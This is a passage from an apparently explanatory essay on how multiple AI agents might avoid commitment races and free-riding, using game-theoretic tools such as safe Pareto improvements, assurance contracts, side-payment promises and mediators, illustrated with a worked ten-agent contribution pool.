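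Repeated dealings may make clashes rarer. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) studies two parties that bargain repeatedly, with each agreement serving as the starting point for the next negotiation. If they are patient and committing costs little, there are equilibria in which both commit to fair demands in almost every period. But agents that lock in a demand before their first meeting have no earlier dealings to learn this from.

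### Refusing an unfair demand just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on AI alignment, replied that commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose two parties are splitting $10, and one commits to taking $6 or leaving both with nothing. The other thinks $5 is fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. However early the first party committed, it gets slightly less on average than the $5 it would get by proposing an even split. The two still reach a deal most of the time.

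With many responders, the same rule can destroy most of the deals. Suppose ten agents are splitting $50 and one demands $6, which leaves about $4.89 for each of the other nine, all of whom must accept. A probability just under 5/6 that the deal goes through would be enough to deter the demand. But if each of the nine separately accepts with probability 5/6, the deal goes through with probability (5/6)^9, or about 0.19.

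| Each responder accepts with probability | Deal survives | Demander expects | Each responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | $6.00 | $4.89 |
| 0.98 | 0.83 | $5.00 | $4.07 |
| 5/6 | 0.19 | $1.16 | $0.95 |

Each responder should therefore accept with probability 0.98, the ninth root of 5/6. To calculate this probability, it has to know how many of the others are following the rule. It also has a reason to let the others do the refusing. If one responder always accepts, its own expected payoff rises from $4.07 to $4.16, but the demander's rises to $5.10, which makes the unfair demand profitable. Deterring unfair demands is thus itself a public good on which responders can free-ride.

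A shared random number would solve both problems. If all nine responders use it to refuse together one time in six, nobody needs to calculate a ninth root, and a responder that accepts when the other eight refuse doesn't change the outcome. But the responders must agree among themselves on the random number and the fair share before the demand arrives.

The rule also doesn't determine what is fair. A party that sincerely believes it deserves $6 could refuse smaller offers just often enough to push the others towards its view. The two sides would then lose some deals, but that is still much better than a war.

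### Keeping a way back

Agents could also make revisable commitments. In the example of the two 60 per cent demands, each AI could keep to its demand unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible one. The Center objects that the other AI would foresee this retreat and so have a reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer a commitment it can't revise.

With many parties, it is also unclear who should back down. If seven agents in the pool have bound themselves to withhold, any one of them could rescue the group by joining the other three as a contributor. That agent would get 1.2 instead of 1. But it would get 2.2 if one of the other six contributed instead, so each of the seven may wait for another to back down.

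DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how an agent can instead commit in stages. Before two agents bargain, each can restrict how it will later bargain, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing better ways to commit. Bargaining begins once both know which program the other has settled on. For example, an agent could bind its successor to treat both sides impartially but leave the exact demand open until it knows more.

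An agent can avoid pressure by closing a channel. If Bob knows that Alice can't see his early demand, he can't use it to influence her. But if Bob closes his channel too, they may not discover a clash in time. DiGiovanni's model covers only two agents. In a group of ten, Alice would have to shut out news of nine others, any of whom might tell her what another had done.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. This seems right for a race, where agents commit before they know enough to predict what the others will do.

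### Making a clash less costly

A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves them all at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. For example, two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as a war would. Both would avoid the damage of fighting without giving up bargaining power.

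*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how programs that read one another can do this. In its example, two AI assistants choose a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the owners don't meet and both get 0. This can happen when each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

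A *renegotiation program* keeps this stubborn strategy as its default, but first works out what would happen if all the programs played their defaults. If the result is wasteful and every program proposes the same improvement, in this case slot 3, they switch to it. Otherwise they play their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, none of them expects to lose by using such a program. The main assumption is that others won't punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. Under the same assumptions, each party is also willing to accept an improvement that gives every party at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, that minimum is 1. The proofs hold for any number of parties.

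How much this guarantee is worth depends on the game. In the ten-agent pool, the minimum is 2.1, which is what a contributor gets when three others free-ride. With four or more free-riders, the outcome isn't efficient, because everyone would gain if all ten contributed. In the $50 split, the minimum is 0, which is no better than having no deal, because an efficient split can give everything to somebody else. Safe Pareto improvements therefore help most when a conflict would be worse for the parties than giving in, as a war often is.

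The Center's agenda describes three reasons why agents might still refuse to take part. Other participants may demand more because a clash has become less harmful, much as insured people may take more risks. Agents that stay out may bargain harder against those that take part. And the parties may insist on different improvements, which brings back the original problem. If ten renegotiation programs of the simplest kind interact and one proposes something different from the rest, all ten return to their defaults.

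The 2024 result avoids these problems partly by assuming that the parties commit independently of one another and can check exactly how each program would have responded to different opponents. The Center wants to find out how far the result depends on these assumptions. A commitment race would encourage a mistake the Center warns about, in which an AI hastily makes a crude commitment that rules out a safe Pareto improvement later.

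### Giving everyone time to withdraw

The *boomerang protocol* is a proposed set of rules for any system on which agents publish commitments. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, its owner decides whether to keep or withdraw it and submits that decision as a *hash*, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the decision without revealing it. A commitment can depend on whether an earlier one stands, but normally not on whether a later one does.

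Suppose Alice and Bob are playing chicken. Alice commits to driving straight, and Bob makes the same commitment one second later. Bob can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't", but Alice can't make her decision depend on his in return. In the pool, the seventh agent to bind itself to withhold would likewise have a clear reason to withdraw, and the first six would keep their commitments.

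This prevents the accident that leaves everyone with 1, but the group still gets only 18. The protocol therefore also lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both owners agree. The last four agents could use this rule to offer full contribution if the first six withdraw. All ten would then get 3, more than the 2.2 or 1.2 they would otherwise get.

The protocol doesn't remove the race to be among the first. In the pool, each of the first six places is worth 1 more than each of the last four, so an agent could pay up to that much to whoever decides the order of transactions. The protocol also requires that agents have no better place to commit. If an agent can announce its decision early through a proxy that everyone trusts, its commitment becomes credible before the tentative period ends.

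### Games in which the order makes no difference

Agents would have no reason to race in a game where committing first brings no advantage. Safe games, described in the third section, are games in which contracts don't change the equilibrium. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call these games *side-contract resilient* in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*. The equilibrium has to stay the same for every order of commitment, and ten agents can commit in 3,628,800 different orders.

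A three-agent game from their later paper on absolute commitments shows how much the order of commitments can matter. A decides whether B or C will choose the outcome. B can choose P or Q, and C can choose R or S. The table shows each agent's ranking of the outcomes, with 4 as the best.

| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 3 |

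Without commitments, A lets B choose, and B picks P. If A can commit first and B second, A threatens to let C choose unless B commits to Q. C would choose S, the worst outcome for B, so B commits to Q. But if C can commit before either of them, it can promise to choose R if A makes this threat. B prefers R to Q, so the threat fails and the outcome is P again. If C can commit only after A and B, it can't stop the threat from working. Landis and Schwartzbach call C's move a "threat to the threat".

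The first user to commit can also affect a large crowd by forcing the others into a lottery for space on a blockchain. According to the 2023 paper, this attack works only if the highest bidders don't value their place much more than those in the middle. For two common distributions of values and certain levels of congestion, the chance that the attack fails becomes negligible as the number of transactions grows.

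The escrow attack from the third section is less worrying than it looks. The seller earns nothing extra when the buyer loses the deposit, so the result depends on assuming that agents prefer to hurt others when it costs them nothing. The resilient scheme sends disputes to an outside judge that sometimes makes mistakes, so a seller that provokes a false dispute risks losing money.

Landis and Schwartzbach note that a game is resilient if its equilibrium is already every agent's favourite outcome. The all-or-nothing deposit contract for the pool meets this condition if the agents deposit in turn and can contribute only through the contract. Nobody can free-ride, so all ten want everyone to deposit, and none gains by committing early. But an agent can still bind itself, before the contract exists, never to sign it. The other nine can then either give up or sign a nine-party contract that pays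 them 2.7 each. If they sign, the agent that stayed out gets 3.7.

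## Contracts with side payments, and who signs them

An agent that binds itself never to sign can free-ride on a contract among the other nine. A contract for the pool therefore has to give agents a reason to sign as well as a reason to contribute once they have signed. Getting agents to sign is much harder than getting signatories to contribute, which is easy even in a very large group.

### Charging signatories who withhold

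As before, a contract moves payoff between its signatories without changing the total. Suppose all ten agents sign a contract under which any agent that withholds pays a charge, which the other nine share equally. An agent gains 0.7 by withholding, so any charge above 0.7 makes contributing better. The table uses a charge of 0.9, so a withholding agent pays each of the others 0.1.

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
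|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Contributing is better by 0.2 in every row, so it is now the dominant action. An agent's share of the others' charges doesn't depend on its own action, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If all ten contribute, nobody pays the charge and each gets 3.

With n agents, the charge must exceed the gain from withholding, which is 1 − r/n. It never needs to exceed 1, because an agent that withholds gains at most the one unit it keeps. A deposit of one unit per agent would therefore cover the charge in a group of any size, provided that someone can tell who withheld and collect the charge.

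### Four signatories and six free-riders

The charge applies only to agents that have signed. If s agents sign and contribute, each gets 0.3s and each outsider gets 1 + 0.3s. At least four agents must therefore sign for the signers to get more than the 1 each they would get if nobody signed. With four signers, each signer gets 1.2 and each of the six outsiders gets 2.2.

Four is also the only stable size. If one of the four refuses, the other three have no reason to go ahead, so the agent that refused gets 1 instead of 1.2. A fifth agent that joined would get 1.5, less than the 2.2 it gets outside. In any larger group, each signatory would do better to leave, as long as the others carried on without it. With a hundred agents and the same multiplier, the stable group has 34 members, who get 1.02 each, while the 66 outsiders get 2.02 each.

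The ten agents also have to settle which four will sign. There are 210 possible groups of four, and every agent would rather be outside the group. Suppose they decide simultaneously, and the contract takes effect if at least four sign. An agent gains 0.2 by signing if exactly three others sign, loses 0.7 if four or more do, and is otherwise unaffected. In the equilibrium where all ten sign with the same probability, the expected gain and loss balance at a probability of about 0.14, and the contract takes effect only 4 per cent of the time.

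Economists use the same kind of game to study climate treaties, which a country can stay out of while benefiting from other countries' cuts. In *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, Hong and Karp (2012) let countries first invest in making cuts cheaper. They found that when countries randomise over joining, participation and welfare are higher in equilibria with more investment, which reverses the usual result. Something similar happens in the pool when a higher multiplier makes contributing more worthwhile. Raising it from 3 to 5 reduces the smallest group that gains from four to three, but when agents randomise, each signs with probability 0.22 and the contract takes effect 37 per cent of the time.

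### Coase's claim about bargaining

The idea that parties can solve such problems by bargaining goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. In 1960 he discussed *externalities*, the effects of one party's actions on others, such as a steel mill's pollution of a laundry. Suppose the pollution costs the laundry 5 and a filter would cost the mill 3. If the mill has the right to pollute, the laundry can pay it 4 to install the filter, and both gain. If the laundry has the right to clean air, the mill still installs the filter, but at its own expense.

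The *Coase theorem* generalises this. If property rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, rational parties will reach an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights. According to Medema (2020), economists don't agree on what the theorem says, and some accept versions that others consider demonstrably false. *Contractual Chains* (Watson, 2024) notes that Coase argued informally, from two-party examples and legal cases. In those examples, neither party can benefit from a deal by leaving others to make it.

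Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a bargain is voluntary only if the parties are free to stay out of it. They therefore add an earlier stage in which each party decides on its own whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain as Coase described. The pool with four signatories has this structure, since the four do the best they can for themselves but have no control over the other six. In Dixit and Olson's model of a public good, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. Healy (2007), in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, summarises another of their results: when parties randomise over taking part, the probability of an efficient outcome falls as the group grows.

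People may behave better than this theory predicts. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (Hong and Lim, 2016) tested it in the laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than predicted, particularly in larger groups. Assuming the same of AI agents would be risky, because they may be instructed to maximise their own returns.

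### Requiring enough signatures

An assurance contract takes effect only if enough parties sign. The strictest form, like the deposit contract in the second section, requires every party to sign. None of the ten agents can then lose by signing, and each is *pivotal*, meaning that if the others sign, its decision determines whether the contract takes effect.

An agent may fail to sign for reasons unrelated to its payoffs, for example because it misreads a clause or its operator is offline. If each agent independently signs with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them sign is 0.60 for ten agents and 0.006 for a hundred.

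The contract could instead take effect once a smaller number of agents have signed, and bind all those who did. The table shows the equilibrium in which every agent signs with the same probability.

| Signatures required | Probability that each agent signs | Probability that the contract takes effect | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 2.39 |
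| 9 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The last row assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If agents fail to sign 5 per cent of the time, requiring nine signatures works better than requiring ten. The contract then takes effect with probability 0.91, and signing is still worthwhile. An agent gains 1.7 by signing if exactly eight others sign and loses 0.7 if all nine others sign, and the first case is likely enough for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss. The contract depends on this unreliability, because if the others signed 99 per cent of the time, an agent's signature would rarely be needed and the agent would do better to refuse.

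A larger group makes this much harder, because each signature is less likely to be decisive. If a contract requires 90 per cent of the agents to sign and the pool's multiplier stays at 3, the probability that it takes effect in the same kind of equilibrium is 93 per cent with ten agents, 23 per cent with a hundred, and close to zero with a thousand.

A *dominant assurance contract* also pays signatories a small bonus if the deal fails. Suppose an organiser offers 0.05 to each signatory when fewer than ten agents sign. Signing is then strictly better than refusing, even for an agent that expects the deal to fail. If each agent signs with probability 0.95, the organiser can break even by charging each agent about 0.03 when the deal succeeds. The bonus can overcome apathy or a small cost of signing, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes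 a further weakness when a contract can succeed without everyone. An agent free-rides because it hopes the project will go ahead without it, but the organiser pays the bonus only if the project fails.

### Whether the others would really drop the deal

All these thresholds assume that no new contract follows a failed one. But if the tenth agent refuses to sign, the other nine can sign a contract among themselves, and the tenth can free-ride on it. If it expects them to do this, it has no reason to sign the first contract. Any of the remaining nine can reason the same way about a contract among eight, and so on until only four are left. The unanimity clause therefore works only if the agents can also commit not to sign a smaller contract later.

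One way to discourage an agent from holding out is to lock up the deposits. A contract could hold every unit it receives until the pool closes, then return them if any are missing. Once nine of ten agents have deposited, the tenth can't hope for a smaller deal, because the other nine have nothing left to contribute to it. But this doesn't help if, before the others deposit, an agent visibly binds itself to refuse.

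### Promises that nobody has to accept

Agents could also make binding promises on their own, such as "I will pay you 2 if you contribute", which need no one else's signature. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied what happens if every party can make such promises before the game starts. Promises can depend on everyone's actions, everyone can see them, and a court enforces them at no cost. One might expect the parties to promise whatever makes the efficient outcome an equilibrium.

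This can fail with two parties. In one of their examples, a contribution costs 5, the first unit of the public good is worth 4 to each party, and the second is worth 3.

| | B contributes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A withholds | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by withholding, and both contributing is an equilibrium. But once B has made this promise, A can do better by changing its own. Suppose A instead promises B slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including A's own. Having to pay B for A's own contribution commits A to withholding, because contributing would now cost A more than it brings in. B's best reply is to contribute alone. A gets almost 3 and B gets almost nothing, for a total of 3 instead of 4.

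B could do the same to A. Since each can secure almost 3 when the other's promises leave it free to do so, and no outcome gives both 3, the only equilibria of the whole game are inefficient. This result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If mutual contribution gave each agent 3, mutual withholding gave each 1, and a lone contributor got 0 while the other got 4, the efficient outcome would be an equilibrium. The laundry's payment to the mill would also be an equilibrium, because only one of those two parties affects the other.

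With three or more parties, the result is much more favourable. A party can rule out one of its own actions by promising a large sum, M, to each of the others if it takes that action. In a two-party game, the other party can cancel this commitment by promising M back, at no net cost. With ten parties, a single agent would have to pay back 9M to cancel it, while receiving only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that promises can then support any outcome in which no party randomises, provided it gives every party at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. Full contribution in the pool meets this condition, since it gives each party 3 and the equilibrium gives each 1.

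For example, each of the ten agents could promise to pay the others 0.9 in total if it alone withholds. Withholding alone would then give it 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by contributing. If one agent refused to make the promise, it would withhold. The other nine promises cover only a lone withholder, so none would apply, and everyone would withhold and get 1. The promises therefore act like a contract that needs all ten signatures.

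This is one of the few results in which adding parties makes cooperation easier. But every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the one where nobody contributes. Jackson and Wilkie also assume that each party deviates only on its own. If nine parties could act together, they could cancel the tenth's promises, and in many games the two-party problem would return. This is a realistic concern when one operator runs several of the agents. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that parties may need contracts that rule out any further contracts between them.

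### Voting on promises or making them in small steps

In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) look for rules that prevent this misuse of promises. They illustrate the problem with two players who each choose A or B. If both choose A, each gets 0. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Both choosing B gives the largest total, 7, but player 2 would need compensation to choose B.

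Player 1 has no reason to offer a large enough payment. A payment of 1 reduces player 2's loss to 2, and player 2 then can't gain by switching away from B. Both choosing B is now an equilibrium, although player 2 would be better off with no payment and both choosing A.

A vote would solve this. After everyone has made their promises, each player votes to accept or void all of them, and a single vote to void restores the original game. Player 1 could then promise 6, giving the players 4 and 3, and player 2 would void anything less. Geffner and colleagues show that with such a vote, any number of players can reach any division of the largest possible total that improves on an equilibrium of the original game. But they call the vote unrealistic because it lets a player cancel promises that others have made binding. A smart contract can let agents vote on the promises it contains, but it can't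 void promises made elsewhere.

In Geffner and colleagues' own protocol, players make small promises over several rounds, with a cap on what each can promise per round. After each round, they continue only if everyone agrees. In the example, player 1 promises 1 more in each of six rounds. Until the sixth promise, both choosing A remains an equilibrium, so if player 1 stops early, player 2 ends the process and they both choose A. The cap prevents player 1 from removing that threat with one large promise. Geffner and colleagues prove that the protocol works for any number of players, provided that tiny changes in payoffs wouldn't destroy the original equilibrium.

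In each round of the pool, each agent could promise to pay another 0.1 if it alone withholds its contribution. After eight rounds, these promises would total 0.8 per agent, and full contribution would be an equilibrium. Ten agents would make 80 promises, and one failure could end the process. If each promise had a 0.99 probability of arriving correctly, all 80 would arrive correctly only 45 per cent of the time. In the general construction, the bound on the number of rounds also grows in proportion to the number of players.

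Geffner and colleagues acknowledge that players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. Players may disagree about how to divide the gains, for instance, and the researchers suggest a default such as an equal split. The protocol also relies on a rule that one refusal ends the promises for everybody. If nine agents could start again without the tenth, the tenth would have the same reason to refuse as before.

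### Chains of two-party contracts

Ten agents may be unable to sign one contract together, perhaps because they use different platforms or their owners deal only with existing partners. Watson asks whether contracts between pairs are enough. The agents must form a connected network, meaning that a chain of possible contracts links any two of them. For ten agents, at least nine of the 45 possible pairs must be able to contract.

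Suppose A wants C to contribute, but A and C can each make contracts only with B. A and B can sign a contract under which B pays A if C withholds. B then has a reason to sign a contract with C that charges C for withholding. B has in effect guaranteed C's conduct, as a firm might vouch for its subcontractor. Watson also calls this an assurance contract, but it assures A about a third party's conduct rather than about how many others will sign.

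He proves that, under certain rules for making contracts, any connected network has an efficient equilibrium, whatever game the parties then play. The rules let pairs sign tentative contracts in sequence and revise them as they learn how their other partners behave. Penalties for cancelling discourage parties from pulling out unless the terms have become very bad for them. Each pair's contract can depend on what anyone in the network does, but not on the terms of other contracts.

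These conditions are demanding because everyone must be able to verify everyone's actions, and an outside authority must enforce all payments. The agents must also coordinate on the efficient equilibrium, since there are inefficient ones. And they may not join at all if they can commit beforehand to staying out. Watson cites a 2016 result by Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva, who found that bargaining can be efficient for any number of parties when all of them can join a single contract, but that efficiency is no longer guaranteed when parties can commit to opting out.

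### Paying agents to stay out

An outsider may prefer that the group doesn't cooperate. Neeman (1999), in *The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem*, shows how cheaply the outsider can prevent cooperation. In his main example, a monopolist faces a possible competitor that needs a minimum share of the market to survive. The monopolist offers customers a small discount if they promise never to buy from anyone else, and guarantees that those who sign will always pay slightly less than its other customers.

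A customer who accepts loses nothing unless that one decision keeps the competitor out. But if almost everyone accepts, the competitor stays out and they all pay the monopoly price. In another equilibrium, just enough customers refuse for the competitor to enter. Each of them has to believe that exactly enough others are refusing. Neeman proves that in a large group, even slight uncertainty about the others rules out this belief, so the customers accept.

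He applies the same reasoning to an employer that pays workers a small bonus never to join a union, and to a person who buys up votes. He concludes that society may have good reason to ban such contracts, even though everyone signs them voluntarily.

A rival of the ten agents could likewise pay them not to sign. Under a firm unanimity clause, an agent that is sure the other nine will sign would demand at least 2 to refuse, because refusing would cut its payoff from 3 to 1. But suppose a hundred agents have a unanimous contract, and each expects the others to sign independently with probability 0.95. Each agent then sees only a 0.006 probability that all 99 others will sign, so its own signature is worth about 0.012 to it. The rival could block the contract by paying a single agent slightly more than that.

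### What cheaper contracts would change

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to make markets more efficient by lowering the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. Agents could also lower the costs of finding out what people want, verifying identities and enforcing agreements. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides on the same work, reason that many transaction costs are labour costs, which advanced AI might cut drastically. But agents may also cause congestion and make prices harder to understand, so Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Both sources discuss markets rather than ten-party agreements.

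Easier contracting would help with the practical work of reaching an agreement. If ten agents each signed with probability 0.999 instead of 0.95, a unanimous contract would take effect 99 per cent of the time instead of 60 per cent. The effort of meeting and reading terms would also be less likely to put agents off. But an agent would still gain more by free-riding on a nine-party contract than by signing a ten-party one. Easier contracting could even make holding out more attractive, because the other nine agents could replace a failed contract at once.

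Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, was initially optimistic about voluntary contracts but came to find free-riding "surprisingly hard to escape". Its essay is about a future in which many people each care a little about the same projects, such as reducing poverty, but much more about private ones. In one model, each of a thousand people values a dollar spent on the shared project at one cent. If 900 sign, each signatory pays a dollar and receives $9 worth of benefit. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, the contract takes effect about 33 per cent of the time.

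A larger population can make an agreement easier in this model, because each person's benefit grows with total spending instead of shrinking as more people share it. But even a very large gain may not be enough. With 100 million people who value the shared spending at 0.001 per cent of private spending, each would get $900 worth of benefit for a dollar, yet Forethought puts the probability of success at 0.001 per cent. Its equation gives about 0.1 per cent, but success would still be very unlikely.

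Forethought's deeper objection applies even to AI agents that could predict one another perfectly. An agent that expects somebody to propose a contract could modify itself to stop caring about the project. The organiser would then leave that agent out of the contract because it would refuse to pay, and the project would still go ahead in a form the agent would originally have liked. If every agent did this, nobody would be left to sign. The organiser could commit in advance to demand payment from everyone who had ever cared about the project, but this would start a commitment race between organisers and contributors. Forethought therefore currently prefers governments that can tax people to pay for such projects. It has looked less closely at contracts with several rounds, where people can see who paid earlier.

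The ten agents in the pool have an easier problem than the millions in Forethought's example, because each signature is much more likely to matter. They can also solve it if they can exclude outsiders from the benefits. If only signatories share the pool, each gets 3 however many sign, and an agent that refuses gets only the 1 it kept. Agents can often exclude outsiders when they pool computing time, but not when they contribute to something that benefits everyone, such as a clean atmosphere or the security of software they all use.

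## Mediators that act for those who delegate

When agents can't stop outsiders from benefiting from a project, they can still make their own contributions depend on who takes part. A *mediator* is a third party that does this by acting for the agents that delegate to it. It works in four steps.

1. The mediator publishes a rule that states what it will do for every possible set of delegators.
2. Each agent decides whether to delegate or to act for itself, without knowing what the others have decided.
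3. Once the decisions are in, the mediator looks up the set of agents that have delegated.
4. It takes the action listed for each of them, while the other agents act for themselves.

Nobody has to delegate, and the mediator has no power over those who don't. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* (2008), illustrates what it can still achieve with the prisoner's dilemma. His mediator cooperates for both parties if both delegate, and defects for a party that delegates alone. With the payoffs from the first section, the game becomes:

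| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A never gets less by delegating than by defecting, and gets more if B also delegates. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to delegate. If a rule makes delegating the best choice for each party when all the others delegate, the result is a *mediated equilibrium*.

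### All ten or nothing

Suppose the mediator for the ten-agent pool contributes for everyone if all ten delegate, and otherwise withholds for everyone who did.

| What the other nine do | Payoff from delegating | Payoff from withholding | Payoff from contributing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delegate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Six delegate, three withhold | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Six delegate, three contribute alone | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

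If the other nine agents delegate, an agent gets 2 more by delegating than by withholding. In every other case, it gets the same either way. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection is still an equilibrium, because one agent's delegation changes nothing when nobody else delegates. But an agent that sees even a small chance of the other nine delegating should expect to get more by delegating too.

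These are the same payoffs as under the all-or-nothing deposit contract. After a failure, however, that contract returns the units, so nine agents can start again without the tenth. A mediator has already acted for its delegators by then, so they have nothing left to renegotiate. To act for them, the mediator must control their actions, for example by holding their units.

The mediator also has to follow a rule that hurts its own clients. If only nine of the ten agents delegate, the mediator could get each of them 2.7 by contributing, but the rule requires it to withhold, which leaves them with 1. The tenth agent will stay out and collect 3.7 if it expects the mediator to contribute anyway. So the mediator needs a way to commit itself to the rule, and it can use the devices from the second section, such as published code on trusted hardware.

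### Who does the reasoning

Under this one known rule, an agent only has to compare delegating with withholding, and delegating is never worse. In the third section, where the agents chose their own thresholds, each had to consider 92,378 cases.

In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), the mediator receives only an agent's decision to delegate. The paper cites a proof by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz that collecting further messages wouldn't let the mediator sustain any additional mediated equilibria. An agent can't pretend to delegate and then do something else, so the delegators don't have to watch one another.

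Delegation shifts the work of choosing actions to whoever writes the mediator's rule. In *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues define a mediator as a list with one entry for each set of delegators, where an entry may be a lottery over actions. Ten agents form 2^10 = 1,024 sets, including the empty one. Each entry needs an action for every agent in its set, so even without lotteries the rule writer must make 5,120 separate choices. If the rule depends only on the number of delegators, it needs just 11 entries, one for each number from 0 to 10.

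Checking the rule can be easier than writing it. The author can show that full delegation is an equilibrium by comparing the entry for all ten agents with the ten entries that leave one agent out. The remaining entries matter only if several agents fail to delegate, through error or by agreement.

### Allowing for absentees

The all-or-nothing rule is as fragile as a unanimous contract, which succeeds only 60 per cent of the time if each of ten agents has a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign.

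A mediator that did its best for whoever delegated would be more forgiving, but it would invite free-riding. In the previous section's pool of ten agents, it would contribute whenever at least four had delegated, which brings back the outcome of four contributors and six free-riders. Ivanov and colleagues found a compromise for a three-agent pool with a multiplier of 2. If only two agents delegate, their mediator contributes for both with probability 0.75. The third agent then expects to end up with 2 units whether it joins or stays out, so it gains nothing by free-riding.

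The same calculation works for the ten-agent pool. Let q be the probability that the mediator contributes when nine agents delegate. The tenth agent expects 1 + 2.7q if it withholds and would get 3 if it delegates, so q can be at most 0.74. Repeating this step for smaller groups gives the highest probability for each group size at which delegating is never worse than withholding.

| Agents that delegate | Probability that the mediator contributes for them | Each delegator expects | Each absentee expects |
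|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 9 | 0.74 | 2.26 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 2.26 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1.38 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 1.17 | 1.38 |

An agent that doesn't delegate has the same expected payoff as it would get by delegating, because the last figure in each row equals the delegators' figure in the row above. Lowering the probabilities slightly would make delegating strictly better than staying out. If agents fail to delegate 5 per cent of the time, this schedule gives the group an average of 2.69 per agent, compared with 2.20 under the all-or-nothing rule.

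A contract that takes effect with nine signatures does slightly better at that failure rate, averaging 2.76. But unlike the schedule, which works at any failure rate, it works only while the agents are unreliable enough for each signature to matter. The schedule's disadvantage is that it relies on an honest lottery, and nobody can tell from a single round whether the mediator kept to a probability of 0.74.

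### Groups that leave together

An equilibrium only guarantees that no agent can gain by leaving the mediator on its own. This guarantee is weak if one operator runs three of the ten agents and can withdraw them all at once. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore defined a *strong mediated equilibrium*, in which no group of agents can make every member better off by leaving the mediator and choosing their actions jointly.

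The all-or-nothing rule for the pool passes this test. When any group leaves, the mediator withholds for the remaining agents, so only members of the group can contribute. A member that contributes gets at most 3, and only if all ten agents contribute. If no member contributes, each gets 1. The graded schedule also passes.

Tennenholtz summarises two general results from this work, which he and Monderer first presented in 2006. Both concern *symmetric* games, in which the parties are interchangeable.

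- If the game is also *balanced*, it has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Balanced means that the parties can divide the total so that no group could get more by itself.
- Any symmetric game among n parties has a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total that resists groups of up to k parties, provided that k! (that is, 1 × 2 × … × k) divides n.

For ten parties, the second result guarantees resistance to pairs, since 2 divides 10, but not to groups of three, since 6 doesn't. The guarantee covers groups of three when there are twelve parties, but doesn't cover even pairs when there are eleven. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 (5!) members, so a mediator for it could resist groups of five. When k! doesn't divide n, a suitable rule may or may not exist.

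A small example suggests why divisibility matters. Suppose each agent picks one of ten tables, and a table pays 3 to each of its occupants if there are exactly two of them and nothing otherwise. A mediator can seat four agents in two pairs and give everyone 3. With three agents, at least one always gets nothing, so a mediator that treats them alike gives each an average of at most 2. Any two could leave the mediator and sit together at the table where it is least likely to put the third, and they would average at least 2.7 each.

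Mediators with more information can do better. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares mediators that differ in what they know and identifies a class that can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against deviations by groups of agents in a very wide range of games.

### Why recommending isn't enough

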